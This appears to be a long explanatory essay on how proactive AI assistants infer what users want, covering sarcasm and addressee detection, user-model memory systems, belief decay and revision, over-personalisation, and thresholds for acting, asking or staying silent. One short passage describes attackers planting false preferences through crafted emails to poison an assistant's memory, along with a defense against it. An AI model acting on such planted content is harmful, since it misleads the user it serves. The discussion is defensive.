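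Even if an assistant knows who is speaking and who is listening, it may not know whose want is at issue. Suppose Dana is talking to her partner about her mother and says, "She needs a new coat before winter." Her mother has the need, but Dana may want to buy the coat herself, or she may be hinting that her partner should.

### One remark in four settings

Suppose a microphone picks up the remark "I'd kill for a week in Lisbon", and Dana's assistant considers whether she wants to go soon enough that it should look up flights. As with Dana's trains, the assistant multiplies the odds that she does by the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the remark is if she wants the trip than if she doesn't. The numbers below are invented.

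| Who says it, and where | Belief before | Likelihood ratio | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana, to her partner while they plan their leave | 20% | 8 | 67% |
| Dana, to a colleague as small talk | 5% | 2 | 10% |
| Dana, sarcastically, after her boss announces a week-long audit in Lisbon | 5% | 0.5 | 3% |
| A guest at Dana's table | 5% | 1 | 5% |

If Dana says "I'd kill for a week in Lisbon" while she and her partner are planning their leave, the remark works as a proposal. Her partner might book something because of it, so Dana has a reason not to say it lightly. It may also be an indirect request, which lets her partner suggest somewhere else without refusing anything. This is one reason people hint to be polite. But politeness can also make the remark weaker evidence of what Dana wants, because she might say it to be agreeable if she knows her partner loves Lisbon.

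When Dana makes the remark to a colleague, no decision depends on it. If the colleague has just complained about the rain, she may only be agreeing that a holiday would be nice, so the remark is better evidence that she wants a break than that she wants to visit Lisbon in particular. If she says the same words sarcastically, they are slight evidence against the trip.

The guest's remark is evidence about the guest. It could be useful to Dana if she is looking for a birthday present, but it doesn't show that she wants to travel. The assistant might mistakenly attribute the remark to her. Suppose that in the first setting the assistant is only 74% sure that Dana spoke, the accuracy Lobandi and colleagues reached, and that a remark by anyone else would leave its belief at 20%. Its belief should then be 0.74 × 67% + 0.26 × 20%, or about 55%, instead of 67%.

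*Evaluating Large language models on Understanding Korean indirect Speech acts*, a 2025 paper on how models interpret hints and other indirect remarks, similarly placed the same utterance in two conversations. In one, the speaker meant it directly, and in the other, the speaker meant it indirectly, such as to make a request. Most of the models were significantly worse at understanding the indirect meaning, with Claude 3 Opus the exception. Today's models are much stronger and probably do better, but the test included the conversation that made the meaning clear. Dana's assistant would need to know that she and her partner were planning their leave, a discussion they might have started days earlier in another room.

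*From Reactive to Proactive* (2026) introduces a benchmark that tests whether a voice assistant can detect an unstated intention from cues such as hesitation or a plan mentioned in conversation. The assistant then proposes an action and asks for confirmation. After the Lisbon remark, for example, it would offer to look up flights rather than booking them.

### Tone, gaze and emotion

The sarcastic Lisbon remark reads as enthusiastic when written down, so the assistant has to notice the tone or know about the audit. People can recognise sarcasm from the voice alone, sometimes before the speaker reaches the sarcastic words, according to research cited in *When Models Hear What They Expect* (2026). Models that receive both sound and text tend to follow the text. *Spoken in Jest, Detected in Earnest* (2025), a review of sarcasm recognition, says that sarcasm often depends on how voice, words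 and facial expression combine, which makes it hard to detect from any one of them.

One sarcasm detector that combines words and voice, described in *Exploration of Perceptual Speech Features for Clinical Decision-Support in Mental Health Care* (2026), was about 70% accurate on a standard set of television clips. It would be much less useful in ordinary conversation, where most remarks are sincere. If one remark in ten is sarcastic, and the detector is right about 70% of sarcastic remarks and 70% of sincere ones, only about 21% of the remarks it flags would be sarcastic. An assistant that ignored every flagged remark would mostly ignore sincere ones.

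Gaze also gives only limited help in identifying whom a speaker is addressing. In the meetings that Lobandi and colleagues studied, speakers looked at the person they were addressing in only 45% of the remarks meant for one person. Errors in measuring gaze can also lower a model's accuracy. *Who Is Talking to the Agent?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o identified the addressee in three-person conversations 80.9% of the time, barely above the 80.6% it would have scored by always giving the most common answer. Adding gaze estimated from video lowered its accuracy to 75.2%. With gaze labelled by hand, Gemini's accuracy in the study by Fukuda and colleagues rose from 61.4% to 64.1%, so accurate gaze data seems to help a little. In examples from *An LLM Benchmark for Addressee Recognition in Multi-modal Multi-party Dialogue* (2025), GPT-4o correctly identified the target of an explicit question,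 but in two other cases it answered that the speaker was addressing nobody in particular.

*When Models Hear What They Expect* notes that emotion-recognition models show the same bias towards words unless developers train them specifically to use the sound. A device that reports anxiety may therefore be reacting to a stressful topic, as Bee may have done. Even a correct reading is weak evidence of what someone wants. If Dana sounds tense when she mentions Lisbon, she might want a holiday, less work, or no more talk of Lisbon.

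### Whispering during a conversation

Chen, Batchelder and colleagues (2025), in *LLAMAPIE*, built an assistant that listens to a conversation and whispers one to three words to the wearer of a headset, such as a name they have forgotten. It works in four steps:

1. A speech recogniser turns the audio into text about a second at a time, while another program marks changes of speaker. The text also contains a marker for each half-second of silence.
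2. At each silence, a small language model with about 1 billion parameters predicts whether the wearer needs help.
3. If it predicts a need, a larger model with 8 billion parameters writes the whisper. It has a short profile of the wearer and notes on two recent events in their life. It can also decide that no help is needed and write nothing.
4. The headset plays the whisper, and the system adds it to the text that both models read, so that they don't keep offering the same help.

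This division saves computing time, because only the small model makes a prediction at every silence. It also reduces false alarms. On 100 samples from recorded practice interviews at MIT, the small model triggered the larger one 222 times, and the larger one responded 101 times. When the researchers trained the larger model without examples of unneeded help, it responded every time. Without earlier whispers in its input, the small model triggered the larger one two to three times as often.

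Real conversations with a whispering assistant hardly existed, so Chen and colleagues had Claude write nearly 8,900 of them for training and testing. Each came with a profile of the wearer, and Claude also marked where the assistant should speak. On test dialogues, 73 to 76% of the small model's calls for help came at a marked point, and 72 to 78% of the marked points received a call. Both figures rose to around 90% when calls one turn early or late also counted. These scores measure agreement with Claude's choices, which may differ from a wearer's.

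In the MIT interviews, the assistant spoke at 5.8% of turns, compared with about 14% in the written dialogues. GPT-4o rated its whispers 3.7 out of 5 in the interviews and 3.9 to 4.2 in the written dialogues. The researchers see the lower frequency as appropriate restraint. They may be right, but nobody had marked where the students wanted help, so the assistant could also have spoken less because it missed many needs.

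They also tested the assistant live with 15 people. Each participant spent three to five minutes memorising a text, such as one about quantum mechanics or an invented person's life, and then answered questions about it in conversation. Participants did this without help, with the whispering assistant, and with GPT-4o on a web page where they could type questions.

| | No help | Whispering assistant | Asking GPT-4o |
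|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 37.0% | 86.7% | 88.9% |
| Average delay before answering | 3.3 seconds | 4.9 seconds | 13.4 seconds |
| Felt disruptive (1 to 5) | not rated | 2.4 | 4.7 |

Compared with asking GPT-4o, the whispers let people get help without stopping the conversation but did not lead to more correct answers. Everyone did the round without help first, so practice may have raised the later scores slightly, but it is unlikely to explain a rise from 37% to 87%.

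The study shows that a system can deliver a useful fact quickly. It is much weaker evidence that a system can infer what people want, because the task had participants answer a question, so they clearly needed the answer. With the Lisbon remark, it is unclear whether Dana needs anything.

### Latent needs in a live transcript

In *PASK*, Xie, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to detect needs that nobody had expressed as a question. Their system reads a live transcript one fragment at a time, together with a profile of the user. It then stays silent, gives quick help such as explaining a term, or searches its memory of the user to prepare fuller help. It can still decide to say nothing after that search.

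The researchers trained the detection model, IntentFlow, on about 100,000 synthetic examples and then on 2,000 real sessions. Participants in the real sessions, or others familiar with the setting, corrected the list of needs, whereas most benchmarks of this kind rely on invented needs. The researchers kept another 100 sessions, with 3,936 turns, as a test. These covered work, learning and daily life, and about 42% of the turns contained a need. GPT-5.2 judged whether a response met the need. The researchers measured accuracy separately on turns with and without a need, then averaged the two figures.

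| Model | Turns with a need | Turns without a need | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| IntentFlow | 83.1% | 85.2% | 84.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.3% | 78.3% | 80.8% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 66.5% | 88.0% | 77.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.9% | 93.4% | 66.2% |
| Qwen3-30B, from which IntentFlow was built | 28.8% | 88.9% | 58.9% |

Several models were good at staying silent but missed most of the needs. Training raised accuracy on turns with a need from 28.8% for the original Qwen model to 83.1% for IntentFlow. IntentFlow also declined less over long conversations. Its average fell from 86.1% in the first four turns to 81.8% in turns 57 to 60, while Gemini 3 Flash fell from 85.6% to 70.8%. The commercial models in the comparison were fast, cheap versions, so the results don't show what the strongest models could do.

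In the benchmark, 42% of turns contain a need, and IntentFlow's scores imply that at most about 80% of its offers meet a real one. If only one turn in fifty contained a need on a device that listens all day, the same accuracy would lower that maximum to about 10%.

The test also leaves out some of the problems that make the Lisbon remark hard to interpret. Each model was told who the main user was, who else was present and what the setting was, so it didn't have to work out that a guest was speaking. It also read a transcript, where sarcastic and sincere versions of the remark would look the same unless the surrounding conversation revealed the sarcasm.

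Twenty people rated how helpful the system was in each of the three settings, mostly giving it 3 or 4 out of 5. Learning scored highest and daily life lowest, with some ratings of 1 or 2. This seems plausible, because someone watching a lecture usually wants to understand it, whereas people chatting at home could want almost anything, including to be left alone. Xie and colleagues conclude that models can often handle simple needs, such as offering to send a message, but still struggle with deeper ones, such as noticing that someone has misunderstood what their boss wants.

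### Adding a camera, location and motion

*ProAgent* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that combines input from a camera in a pair of glasses with sound, motion and location data from a phone. It also reads short descriptions that users write about themselves, such as "I am price-sensitive". From these it predicts whether the user needs help. If so, it can use tools to check bus timetables or compare prices, for example, before showing a suggestion in the glasses.

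The camera normally takes a picture once a minute, because filming all the time would drain the battery. It switches to one every five seconds when the user is moving or near somewhere help is likely to be useful, such as a shop or a station. A model then describes the scene and decides whether to help. Before showing a suggestion, the system checks whether the view has stayed steady over several frames, which suggests that the user is looking at a product rather than walking past it. The system also drops suggestions that closely resemble recent ones. Without these two checks, it showed nearly twice as many suggestions, while its F1 score hardly changed.

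For the main test, 20 volunteers recorded 92 hours of their lives in five cities, then watched the recordings and marked when they would have accepted help, and what kind. These periods averaged 2.8 minutes, so a delay of a few seconds mattered little. Compared with other systems, ProAgent's timing was up to 27.7% more accurate, with up to 20.5% fewer false alarms and 9.2% fewer missed needs. About 85% of the same volunteers were satisfied and willing to use it in daily life, and 75% found its suggestions useful.

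The volunteers judged their own needs, which is a strength of this study because an outside annotator could only have guessed at them. But they probably missed some. Yang and colleagues found that people might not mark a reminder to get up and move as something they needed, yet accept it once they saw it. The labels also followed a list of 20 common services, so they may have left out wants that none of these services could meet. The volunteers were all students or researchers, with an average age of 24, so people with other routines might rate the system differently.

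The successful examples mostly depend on places and objects, such as train times near a station or prices for headphones on a shelf. A camera provides good evidence of such needs, but it would add little to the Lisbon remark, except perhaps by showing who said it or that Dana had a calendar open.

Without users' written descriptions of themselves, ProAgent's F1 score fell by 15.1%, mainly because it missed more needs. Even with them, many of its false alarms came from not knowing the person well enough. It offered price comparisons for cheap groceries to someone who wanted them only for expensive purchases, and bus times at stops that people rarely used. The sensors had correctly detected the shop and the bus stop, but they couldn't show whether the person wanted help there.

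## How an assistant builds a model of one person and keeps it current

To learn that someone wants price comparisons for headphones but not for groceries, an assistant has to keep what it observes and use it later. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this with almost anything a person does on a computer. Its General User Model, or GUM, is a store of plain sentences about one person, each with a confidence between 0 and 1. The person can read, edit and delete these sentences. The researchers also built Gumbo, an assistant that uses the store to suggest ways to help and, where it can, carries them out.

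### From a screenshot to a belief

When a friend's wedding invitation appeared on Shaikh's screen, GUM could record the invitation with a confidence of 1.0, because it was there to read. It could also record that Shaikh needed to buy or rent a suit, but only with a confidence of 0.4, because nobody had said so. GUM produces and updates such statements in four steps:

1. **Observe.** When the person types or clicks, GUM takes a screenshot. A model that can read images turns it into text, describing what is on the screen and what the person did. A privacy filter then blocks material the person would probably not want GUM to keep.
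2. **Propose.** A language model explains what the observation suggests about the person and then writes the statement. It also rates the evidence from 1 to 10, which GUM rescales into the confidence. Its instructions tell it to rate conservatively, because someone may only have glanced at a program that was open.
3. **Retrieve.** GUM searches its store for older statements that share words with the new one, favouring recent ones and avoiding near-duplicates. A language model then sorts the results into practically identical, related and unrelated.
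4. **Revise.** The language model reads the new statement alongside the related old ones and the observations behind them, and rewrites them. Confidence can rise or fall. A statement that falls to zero stays in the store, but searches no longer return it by default.

In the wedding case, the store also held statements that Shaikh was probably going to the wedding in Chicago (0.8), owned no suitable formal wear (0.6) and had to watch their budget (0.5). From these, Gumbo could suggest looking for cheap suit rentals in Chicago. The language model uses all the statements together to choose a helpful suggestion, without a formula for combining the numbers. If the first two statements were independent, the chance that both are true would be 0.48, so a suggestion that rests on several plausible statements can easily be wrong.

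In the paper's example of revision, the confidence also rises more than the evidence justifies. GUM had one statement, at 0.6, that the user periodically views ice cream recipes while writing, and a new one, also at 0.6, that the user had sent ice cream recipes to a colleague during a meeting. It merged them into "User is regularly distracted by ice cream recipes", at 1.0. The two observations support each other, but if each had independently moved an even guess to 0.6, Bayes' rule would give odds of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 to 1, or a probability of about 0.69. The merged statement also claims more than either original, which should make it less certain.

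### How often the beliefs are right

To test GUM, Shaikh and colleagues had 18 people run it on their last 200 emails. Each person judged whether 30 statements were accurate, ten from the full system and ten from each of two reduced versions. The researchers picked statements across the range of confidence. Participants also compared the versions' statements directly.

| Version | Accurate statements | Brier score | Comparisons won |
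|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 76% | 0.17 | 62% |
| Without retrieval | 73% | 0.36 | 46% |
| Without retrieval or revision | 74% | no confidences to score | 42% |

The *Brier score* measures how well the confidences match the facts:

Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

The score is the average squared difference between each statement's confidence and its outcome, which is 1 if the statement is accurate and 0 if it isn't. Lower scores are better. If Shaikh did need a suit, the squared difference for the statement at 0.4 is (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36, and if not, it is 0.16. A system that gave every statement a confidence of 0.5 would score 0.25.

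The three versions were about equally accurate. Retrieval mainly improved the confidences, and people preferred the full system's statements. The score of 0.17 is only slightly better than what a system would get by attaching 0.76 to every statement, which is 0.76 × 0.24 ≈ 0.18. GUM's confidences still carried some information, since every statement with the highest confidence was accurate. Most of the error came from statements that were true more often than their confidence implied. If that pattern is stable, raising the lower confidences would improve the score.

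The Brier score gives the same penalty, 0.36, for assigning a probability of 0.4 to a true statement as for assigning 0.6 to a false one. Shaikh and colleagues consider underconfidence the better error, because an overconfident system may wrongly assume it knows what the user prefers, while an underconfident one adapts more cautiously. An assistant that is unsure whether Dana likes jazz may ask before buying tickets, whereas one that is wrongly certain she does will buy tickets she doesn't want. Underconfidence is the better error as long as the assistant responds to doubt by asking or doing nothing. It is the worse error if, for example, the assistant doubts that a guest has a nut allergy and orders a dessert with nuts anyway.

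The second study was closer to everyday use. Five people let Gumbo watch their screens for five days. It only collected observations on the first day, then also made suggestions on the other four. Participants judged 79% of the sampled statements accurate (±7 points), but the Brier score was 0.28 (±0.04). The paper calls this calibrated, which seems too favorable, since a constant guess of 50% would have scored better, at 0.25, and a constant 79% better still, at about 0.17. The error again came from underconfidence, so the screen study is much stronger evidence for the accuracy of GUM's statements than for their confidences.

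The five participants rated a quarter of the suggestions 6 or 7 out of 7. One received a plan for moving house that took account of their roommate, budget and move-in date, although half the conversation with the roommate was not in English. About 21% of the suggestions were on the right track but failed when Gumbo tried to carry them out. Others were for things the person had already done. Two of the five wanted to keep using the system. But all five were acquaintances of the researchers, or acquaintances of acquaintances, and five people are too few to show how often such a system would work for anyone else.

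### Where wrong beliefs come from

One participant in the email study found that GUM had used a phishing email to draw conclusions about their interests, with fairly high confidence. An incoming email is mostly evidence of what the sender wants, since the recipient chooses only whether to open, answer or delete it. GUM made this mistake even though it had some evidence of those choices, because the exported emails included replies and whether the person had read each message.

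Shaikh and colleagues warn that an attacker could do this deliberately, by writing messages that plant a false preference. *CAPTURE* (2026) tries to distinguish such planted content from a genuine change of mind, and sometimes asks the user. On its own test data, it reached a precision of 0.79 and a recall of 0.70 while asking in 7.8% of cases. Another test replayed real users' histories with six attacks added to each. In that replay the user's answers were always correct, but someone answering in a hurry might make mistakes.

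GUM also sometimes built its picture of a person around one hobby, a recent purchase or their financial decisions. One participant explained that the emails in that account were "not representative of my life". A shop may send five emails about one pair of boots, while a weekly walk with a friend produces none. An assistant that treats the inbox as a fair sample will conclude that the boots matter more than the walk, and more emails of the same kind would not correct this.

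Google has reported similar errors in Personal Intelligence, a feature that lets its Gemini assistant draw on a user's mail, photos and other Google data. The examples below come from *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026), except the golf course one, which comes from *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* (Woodward, 2026).

| Evidence | What the assistant may conclude | What it missed |
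|---|---|---|
| A receipt for heavy metal concert tickets | The user likes heavy metal | They were a present for a brother |
| Hundreds of photos taken at a golf course | The user loves golf | The user goes there for a son |
| An order for the first book in a series | The user would like the second | The user returned the first the next day |
| Frequent interest in coffee shops | A trip to Australia should centre on coffee shops | The user wants to see Australia |

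Google gives no figures for how often these errors happen. Further evidence, such as an email confirming the book's return, could fix the first three. In the coffee case, the belief is true, and the error is applying it to the whole trip.

### Fading with age

A belief can also be right when the assistant stores it and wrong a month later. GUM's main protection against this is to let statements fade. The language model gives each one a decay factor α (alpha), and when GUM searches its store, it multiplies the statement's relevance by

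exp(−α × k × age)

where k = 2 and age is in days. After one day, a statement with an α of 0.1 keeps 82% of its weight and one with an α of 1 keeps 14%. A high factor therefore means fast fading.

In the paper's prose, however, a higher score means slower decay. "Author is a Ph.D. student" decays slowly, with a factor of 1.0, while a note about debugging a memory leak is transient, with a factor of 0.6. Under the formula, the Ph.D. statement would lose 86% of its weight overnight and the memory leak note only 70%. The ice cream example seems to follow the formula, because the lasting habit has a lower decay score than the two statements it replaced. But under the instructions for rating Gumbo's suggestions, those that stay useful for a long time get a high decay score. It is unclear which convention the running system followed. If the language model gave lasting facts high scores and GUM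 then applied the formula as printed, the most durable facts would have faded fastest. The email study might not have revealed this, because its reduced versions removed retrieval entirely and did not test decay separately.

Even with the convention that fits the formula, statements fade very quickly. This kind of curve suits a fact with the same chance of ending every day, and an α of 0.1 implies that such a fact lasts five days on average. At that rate, a statement has a quarter of its weight left after a week and 0.2% after a month. To keep half its weight for a year, it would need an α of about 0.001, but the lowest score on the model's ten-point scale gives 0.1. New evidence can produce a fresh statement, and an application can switch off the decay when it searches. The decay changes only how easily a search finds a statement, so an outdated one that turns up still has its original confidence.

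The age of a belief is a poor guide to whether it still holds, and better decay rates would not fix that. Suppose Dana has been a vegetarian for six years and starts eating meat again on a Tuesday. Her assistant's six-year-old belief that she is vegetarian is false by Wednesday, even if she mentioned her diet on Sunday. If the assistant's confidence in old beliefs decays slowly, it will keep suggesting vegetarian meals for months. If that confidence decays quickly, the assistant would have kept losing track of her diet during the six years when the belief was true.

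Fading out old preferences works better for interests that wear off gradually. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) analysed 1,554 sustained patterns of interest in records of what people engaged with online. In 77%, people kept returning to the same category, and in 13%, their interest faded. The paper also tested whether assistants still used a short-term preference after it had expired. The best system, GPT-5.5 with a written memory, did so in 25.7% of cases, and the worst, which retrieved stored facts by topic, did so in 51.4%. A search by topic will keep finding an expired preference because it is still on topic.

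An assistant can instead keep a summary of the person's preferences and edit it as they change. *VitaBench 2.0* (2026) followed one simulated user who stopped eating pork and spicy food and took up Cantonese dishes and durian. The assistant crossed out the old tastes in its summary and added the new ones. It also kept lasting requirements, such as delivery within 30 minutes, when the current request didn't mention them. A memory that returned the passages most similar to the request did neither reliably. This is a single case, but it illustrates why revising a belief can work better than waiting for it to fade.

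### When news about one thing changes another

Before an assistant can revise a belief about a user, it has to notice that the belief may be out of date. People rarely announce that an old preference no longer applies. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who says they enjoy cycling to work every day and, months later, mentions that they broke a leg playing basketball. The second remark doesn't mention cycling, but it should change the assistant's answer when the user asks for help planning the week's commute.

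Their test contains 400 such conflicts, hidden in conversation histories of up to 150,000 tokens (word fragments). In half of them, the new remark concerns the same fact as the old one, as when someone who lived in Seattle sets up utilities for a flat in Portland. In the others, as with the broken leg, the change has a knock-on effect on something else. The researchers asked about each conflict in three ways. The most accurate of the existing models they tested, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, did as follows:

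| Type of question | Same fact | Knock-on effect |
|---|---|---|
| Direct: does the user still cycle to work? | 92% | 69% |
| Based on the old belief: plan maintenance for the bike they ride daily | 30% | 14% |
| Neutral: suggest a commute for this week | 71% | 55% |

Its average was 55.2%, while GPT-5.4 scored 15.7%. Gemini could usually identify an outdated belief when asked directly, but it often went along with a request that assumed the belief was still true. The neutral question is the closest comparison to an unprompted suggestion, because nobody prompts the assistant to check.

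Some of the intended answers are debatable. In one example, a user who had grown used to life in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in a boot during relentless dry heat. The intended answer is that the user no longer lives in Portland, but they could be on holiday. Similarly, a broken leg only suspends a cycling habit, so an assistant that deleted the habit would be wrong again once the user recovered.

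Chao and colleagues found that LightMem, the best of the existing memory systems they tested, often retrieved the old entry that conflicted with new information but flagged only 3.3% of those entries for an update, so the store kept both versions. Their prototype marks each affected belief as still valid, outdated, replaced or unknown when new information arrives, and also checks beliefs in other areas of life that the information might affect. With the same language model, GPT-4o-mini, this raised accuracy from 8.7% to 68.0%. Accuracy on the neutral questions was only 32% and 43%, so recording a change correctly did not ensure that later answers reflected it.

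GUM also revises beliefs when new observations arrive, but only those its search finds, and the search starts from shared words. "Broke a leg playing basketball" shares no important words with "cycles to work every day", so the revision step would probably never receive the two together.

*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) measured this weakness using six months of generated conversation for each of 360 simulated users. Some users' preferences changed after a life event, and they mentioned the event without stating the new preference. One user liked philosophical discussion in the form of questions, then became a chief executive and wanted direct advice. A keyword search for ten passages relevant to a question found the conversation about the life event 18.5% of the time. Picking ten passages at random would have found it 22.1% of the time.

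In the main test, 25 models chose among five replies, one of which suited the user's old preference. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, was right 52.8% of the time. On average, 29.2% of the models' wrong answers were the outdated reply, compared with 25% if they had spread their errors evenly across the four wrong replies. They were only 2.7 percentage points less accurate on changed preferences than on unchanged ones. The low scores therefore mostly reflect how hard the questions were, since the researchers had selected ones that five models got wrong without the history. When a user had expressed the preference within the previous two weeks, the outdated reply accounted for 47.7% of errors, so even a recently mentioned preference may be out of date.

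A smaller test gives stronger evidence that the models had trouble inferring the change. Li and colleagues gave two much newer models only the relevant conversations for 200 questions. GPT-6 Astra was right 27% of the time and Gemini 4 Argon 58%, no better than with the full history. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised GPT-6 Astra's accuracy by 22 points and Gemini 4 Argon's by 11. People could usually infer the change. When they read the event conversation for 60 of the questions and knew the old preference, the majority picked the intended new preference for 87% of the questions.

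But an assistant that changed its beliefs after every event would also do badly. To set a realistic rate of change, the researchers surveyed 160 people over 13 weeks. Participants described a new experience they had planned and rated six preferences it might affect, once before the experience and again two weeks later. After 17.5% of the experiences, two to five of the six ratings had moved by three points or more on a seven-point scale. Major events such as a divorce may well change more. Still, 59% of the benchmark's questions involve a changed preference, so a model tuned to score well on it could learn to expect change too often. After most events, an assistant would do better to lower its confidence in the related beliefs and look for further evidence.

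### Real change or inconsistency

Some of those ratings may have changed for no particular reason. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) tested how consistent people are when nothing relevant has happened. In three to five sessions within about two weeks, 404 people chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Each session had 60 pairs. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session, with the details in a different order each time. On average, people changed their answer to the same pair 6 to 20% of the time, and more often when the choice was hard.

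The researchers also fitted a statistical model to each person's answers in each session, to see whether the person was weighing the patients' features differently. They split people at the median on both measures:

| | Stable weighing | Shifting weighing |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent answers | 147 people | 49 people |
| Inconsistent answers | 55 people | 153 people |

People with consistent answers tended to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. This may be because they had worked out what mattered to them, or because they got tired and started taking shortcuts. A system should favour their later answers in the first case and their earlier answers in the second. Keswani and colleagues point out that the choices alone can't show which explanation is right, so a system would need to know people's reasons. Models trained on one person's answers also had an error rate 16 percentage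 points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for the most stable group.

People may be more consistent about food than about hard moral choices such as those about kidney transplants, but the same problem arises when Dana, a vegetarian for six years, orders a lamb curry. Suppose her assistant starts with a 5% probability that her diet has changed. If it has, she orders meat 85% of the time. If it hasn't, she still orders it 15% of the time, for guests or by mistake. One meat order raises the probability of a change from 5% to 23%, a second to 63% and a third to 91%. This calculation assumes that the orders are independent. If all three were for a brother who was staying the week, they should count as one piece of evidence.

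A direct remark from Dana would settle the matter faster, but the assistant has to give her a chance to make one. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) found that an agent that only asked questions before acting did well at first but struggled when preferences changed, because its memory seemed clear and it had stopped asking. An agent that took corrections after acting could replace the outdated belief no matter how confident it had been. But corrections don't always last. Google warns that Gemini may suggest a steakhouse a week after a user tells it "I don't usually eat steak."

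### True beliefs in the wrong place

An accurate, current belief about the user can still spoil an answer if the assistant uses it where it isn't relevant, as with the coffee shops in Australia. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 language models for this. Each model received a list of remembered facts about a user and a question from another area of life. Irrelevant facts distorted 53% of the median model's answers. A second set of questions called for neutral answers, but the memories included the user's beliefs or identity. The median model slanted its answer towards the user in 97% of these cases.

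These rates don't reflect everyday use, because the researchers searched for combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, then checked those combinations on other models. The results do show that the problem is widespread among models and that avoiding it is a separate skill from using memory well. GPT-5.2 had the fewest failures of both kinds, but Claude Opus 4.5 was best at using a remembered fact when the question called for it.

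*OP-Bench* (2026) attributes such errors to memory systems that retrieve facts even when none are relevant, and to language models that then give those facts too much weight. One partial remedy is to sort the memories by area of life, such as health or work, before the model reads them. In *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the best version of this method reduced leakage between areas by 8.8% on average across seven models, without making useful memories less useful. Searching more selectively can miss relevant memories. In *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), which tested preferences about how an assistant should interact with its user, systems that retrieved individual memories rarely found the one that applied. A memory kept in files did better but applied preferences in situations they did not fit.

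All of these tests rely on someone other than the user to define a good answer. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) instead had 87 people collect memories from their own ChatGPT accounts and compare pairs of answers to questions they had really asked. They were not told to favour personalisation. The same model wrote both answers in each pair, one with the memories and one without, and the researchers varied how strongly they told it to use the memories.

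| Instruction to the model | Preferred the answer with memory | Preferred the answer without | About the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use memories only if they would clearly improve the answer | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Use memories where relevant | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Use memories whenever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |

Behind these averages, results differed widely between models. With the middle instruction, people preferred Claude Opus 5's answer with memory (48% to 37%) and GPT-5.2's (44% to 35%), but strongly preferred Gemini 3.1 Pro's answer without it (60% to 31%). How a model uses what it remembers may therefore matter more than whether it remembers. The researchers picked the questions where memory changed the answer most, so the figures don't describe ordinary questions, where memory may make little difference. When ten participants repeated some of their judgements three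 days later, they favoured the same answer only 68% of the time, so inconsistency probably explains part of the near-even average split.

The study also had language models judge the same pairs, with access to the users' memories. The models chose the personalised answer substantially more often than the users did. Developers often use such judges to train and compare assistants because they are much cheaper than asking people. An assistant tuned to score well with these judges could mention a user's job, diet and marathon training more often than the user would like.

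## Deciding whether to act, ask or stay silent

An assistant that knows a good deal about someone must still decide, at every moment, whether to act on that knowledge. Microsoft researchers began working on this decision in 1993 with the Lumière project, which tried to recognise when a person using Excel needed help, and with what.

*The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 2013; first presented in 1998) describes how the team began by testing whether people could work out what a software user needed and give useful advice. Volunteers worked on spreadsheet tasks and believed that an experimental program was giving them tips. The tips came from Excel experts in another room, who could see the volunteers' screens but did not know what the tasks were. The experts could often work out what someone was trying to do, but usually with some doubt, and their bad guesses misled the volunteers,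 who read the tips carefully and tried out the features they described even when the advice was wrong. The experts took this as a sign that they had guessed right and sent more tips like it. With practice, they gave less advice and began it with phrases such as "if you are trying to".

The prototype looked for similar clues, such as a search through several menus, a sudden pause, or an action that the person immediately reversed. It used these clues and the person's level of expertise to calculate how likely each of about 40 problems was. It separately estimated how likely the person was to want help at that moment, since someone struggling with a chart may still prefer to be left alone. It offered help only when this estimate passed a threshold, which people could adjust with a slider from "bother me less" to "bother me more". The offer appeared in a small window that did not interrupt typing.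 If the person ignored it, the window showed a brief apology and closed.

In 1997 Microsoft shipped the Office Assistant, which used only part of this work:

| | Lumière prototype | Office Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Problems covered | About 40, in Excel | Up to thousands in each Office program |
| Evidence from behaviour | Patterns of actions over time | A few recent actions |
| The person's expertise | Kept in a lasting profile | Ignored |
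| Typed questions | Combined with recent actions | Analysed separately |
| Unprompted help | When the person probably wanted it | Tips triggered by fairly simple rules |

The probabilistic model ran only when someone asked for help. Horvitz recalls in *Lumiere Project* that the researchers were concerned when they heard about the rule-based tips, which they expected to distract people, and hoped that later versions would use the Bayesian method to decide when to interrupt. So the interruptions people remember the paperclip for probably came more from those rules than from the research. Lumière's own interruptions might not have been popular either, as Horvitz and colleagues give no figures for how often people welcomed them.

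### Two thresholds

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) set out the general rule. Its example is LookOut, a program that read each email as the user opened it and estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule something. LookOut could then create an appointment or do nothing, and the user either wanted an appointment or didn't, which makes four possible outcomes. Each has a *utility*, a number for how good it is for the user. Asking first adds two more outcomes. The utilities below are made-up numbers for an email in which a friend suggests lunch with Dana on Thursday.

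| | Dana wants a calendar entry | Dana doesn't want one |
|---|---|---|
| Create the entry | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Ask her | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Do nothing | 0.2 | 1.0 |

If p is the probability that she wants the entry, the expected utility of creating it is

p × utility if wanted + (1 − p) × utility if unwanted

and the same formula gives the expected utility of the other options. Without the option of asking, creating the entry is worth p and doing nothing is worth 0.2p + (1 − p) = 1 − 0.8p. These are equal when p = 1 ÷ 1.8 ≈ 0.56, so the program should act above that threshold and stay silent below it.

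Asking is worth 0.8 whatever Dana wants, so there are now two thresholds instead of one. The assistant does best by staying silent when p is below 0.25, asking when p is between 0.25 and 0.80, and acting when p is above 0.80.

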